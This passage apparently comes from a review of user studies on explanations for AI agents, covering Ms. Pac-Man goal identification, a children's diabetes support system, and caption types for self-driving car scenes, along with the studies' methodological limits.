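Accuracy with the sentence about the next action had a similar peak, at 46.5% for the agent that wanted to survive, and averaged about 23% for the other goals. The peak probably reflects what people expected of the game. They chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 answers across all goals, so they were bound to be right fairly often when it was correct.

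When people saw the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. The map may have accurately shown which features influenced the agent, but people misunderstood why those features mattered. The map would be a useful clue only if the features that influenced the agent were also the ones the viewer considered important.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. But with the sentence about the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers and got only 28% of those right. The very confident answers were the least accurate, at 21%.

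People's ratings of their own understanding did not match their accuracy. They felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but got about half as many answers right with the sentence. They felt they understood the reward forecast least, but their accuracy with it was the second highest.

These results are strong evidence against judging explanations by how well people say they understand them. They are weaker evidence about explanations in general, because none of the four methods is causal or contrastive. The forecast gives expected rewards but, unlike reward decomposition, doesn't compare them with those of a rejected action. The study also didn't test anything like the action influence models that improved prediction in StarCraft II.

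The video may have succeeded without explaining anything, since it showed the agent playing and people could work out the goal by watching. The study had no group without explanations, though the sentence about the next action is close to the minimal description that Gyevnar and Towers suggest as a baseline. Adding a group that watched an ordinary clip of the same length would show whether choosing a similar situation from training makes a difference.

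Towers and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and each person's score is unreliable because there were only four questions per method. The survey tested comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later. The agents sometimes played badly, which would make their goals harder to recognise even from a perfect explanation.

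### Children who followed advice less often

In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019), children with diabetes followed their support system's suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. They used the system for months, whereas people in the Ms. Pac-Man study took a median of 14 minutes. Each child alternated between periods with and without explanations, so differences between children are unlikely to account for the result.

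Kaptein and colleagues also counted how often children continued the system's quiz, asked for another tip or requested an explanation, and found no other effects of explanations. Because they measured several outcomes, the one effect they found could be due to chance. They saw no sign of the increase in motivation that they had expected from earlier work.

According to Winikoff, the researchers suspected that advice is less appealing when it includes what one already knows. If so, it would help to explain only what is new to the child. Motivation also depends on more than explanations. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* describes an earlier test in the same project, in which 11 children used the system at home for about two weeks. Those who felt closer to the robot used it more.

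Following advice less often isn't always a bad result, since a child may sensibly skip a quiz on something they have mastered. A count of accepted suggestions doesn't distinguish that child from one who skips a quiz they need. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to know which suggestions were worth following, just as anyone studying trust needs to know which agents deserve it.

### Who broke the rules of the road?

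Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, reports a study that measured performance, trust and opinion together. It divided 101 people into four groups and showed them 24 driving scenes as sequences of still pictures. Each group read a different type of caption, which the researchers had written by hand. In one scene, a car pulls out of a side road and the self-driving car has to stop:

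- **What:** it stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle.
- **Why not:** it couldn't continue because a vehicle had unexpectedly come out of the side road, and the rule is that vehicles on the side road must yield.

The "why" captions gave the circumstances and the rule as reasons for what the car did, and the "what if" captions gave the outcome of a possible action.

Everyone then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions. Ten questions asked who had broken the rules of the road, which Omeiza calls accountability. Ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene. Guessing would give an average score of 7.5.

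| Type of caption | Quiz score out of 30 | Rating of the explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The "why not" group was significantly better than every other group, including the "why" group (p = 0.007), at saying who had broken the rules. It also did better than the "why" group on the prediction questions (p = 0.04), which is some evidence of better understanding. Its total score was significantly higher than those of the "what" and "what if" groups, but not that of the "why" group. Winikoff therefore summarises the study as showing that contrastive explanations improved the assignment of accountability but not understanding, which is right for the total score.

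The "why not" captions may have helped because they stated the road rule, rather than because they drew a contrast. For near misses and collisions, their template required the researchers to state the rule emphatically, while the "why" captions only mentioned the offence. Someone who has read the full rule is better prepared to answer a question about who broke it. A fairer test would give both groups the same rule and vary only whether the caption mentions the alternative.

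*Why Not Explain?*, which reports on the same study, concludes that explanations with causes improved performance and understanding. The quiz scores support this for "why" and "why not" captions, but the group given "what if" captions, which Omeiza also classes as causal, scored lowest. The "what" captions are also an imperfect comparison, because "to avoid a collision" already gives a purpose for stopping.

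People rated the "why" captions highest, and significantly higher than the "why not" captions, although the "why not" group scored higher on the quiz. Ratings and quiz scores correlated only weakly (0.19), and the correlation narrowly missed significance.

Trust in self-driving cars mostly fell after people saw the scenes, and fewer said they would like to start using such cars. The change in trust had almost no correlation with quiz scores (0.04). A fall was reasonable, since some of the scenes showed the car in near misses and crashes. But the study can't show whether the captions made trust more appropriate, because it didn't compare a better car with a worse one. In collisions, the template for "why not" captions had the car explain why it was in the right, so people had little chance to learn what an explanation looks like when the car is at fault.

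### Why results vary by scenario

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues also report in *Towards Accountability* that the type of caption mattered most in emergencies and collisions. When everyone obeys the rules, people can follow the scene without much help, so a better explanation can improve their scores only a little. An emergency vehicle that can legally ignore the usual rules is harder to understand. In those scenes, the "why not" group did significantly better than all three others.

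Other differences come from how well the explanation fits the question the person has. Winikoff suggests that some contrastive explanations did badly because they compared the agent's choice with an alternative that nobody had considered. The test can also favour one explanation. For example, the minus sign in the reward forecast happened to answer the question about one Ms. Pac-Man agent. Similarly, naming a later action helped most in the StarCraft II scenario where people had to choose a useful next step.

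An average across scenarios can therefore mislead. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 30 points in emergencies and lowers it by 2 points in ordinary driving. A study with equal numbers of both would show an average gain of 14 points. But if one journey in a hundred involved an emergency, the average effect over all journeys would be a loss of about 1.7 points. The explanation could still be worth giving in emergencies, but the car should leave it out in ordinary driving.

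Adding participants to a study with only a few scenarios makes the results more precise for those scenarios, but doesn't show whether they hold in others. Testing that requires many scenarios, preferably drawn from the agent's ordinary operation rather than chosen because they make the explanation look interesting.

### Paid volunteers and short clips

Many of these studies recruit people through websites that pay them to complete surveys, which makes it affordable to compare several explanations on a hundred people or more. But the participants have no stake in the agent, and some will hurry. Omeiza accepted only people with a record of approved work on the website, which helps to keep out careless answers. But the participants had to imagine being passengers while looking at still pictures, and nobody had to decide in a second or two whether to brake.

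Studies may also test the wrong people. Towers and colleagues designed goal identification to resemble debugging, which developers do, but tested it on members of the public with at least a secondary education. A developer who knows what an expected reward is might do much better with the reward forecast. Experience can also change how people respond to a bad explanation, as it did for the clinicians who resisted misleading advice.

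Short tasks can't show how people respond to an explanation once it becomes familiar. With repeated use, people may learn to read a difficult chart, or may stop reading a sentence they have seen many times. They also learn how reliable the agent is by using it, and may then rely less on its explanations. Kaptein and colleagues could observe some of these effects because the children used the system for months, though the study covered only one system and one group of users.

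Researchers could test debugging more realistically by giving developers several agents, some with planted faults, and as much time as they would spend on a real bug. They could then compare the number of faults found, sound agents rejected and hours spent with and without explanations.
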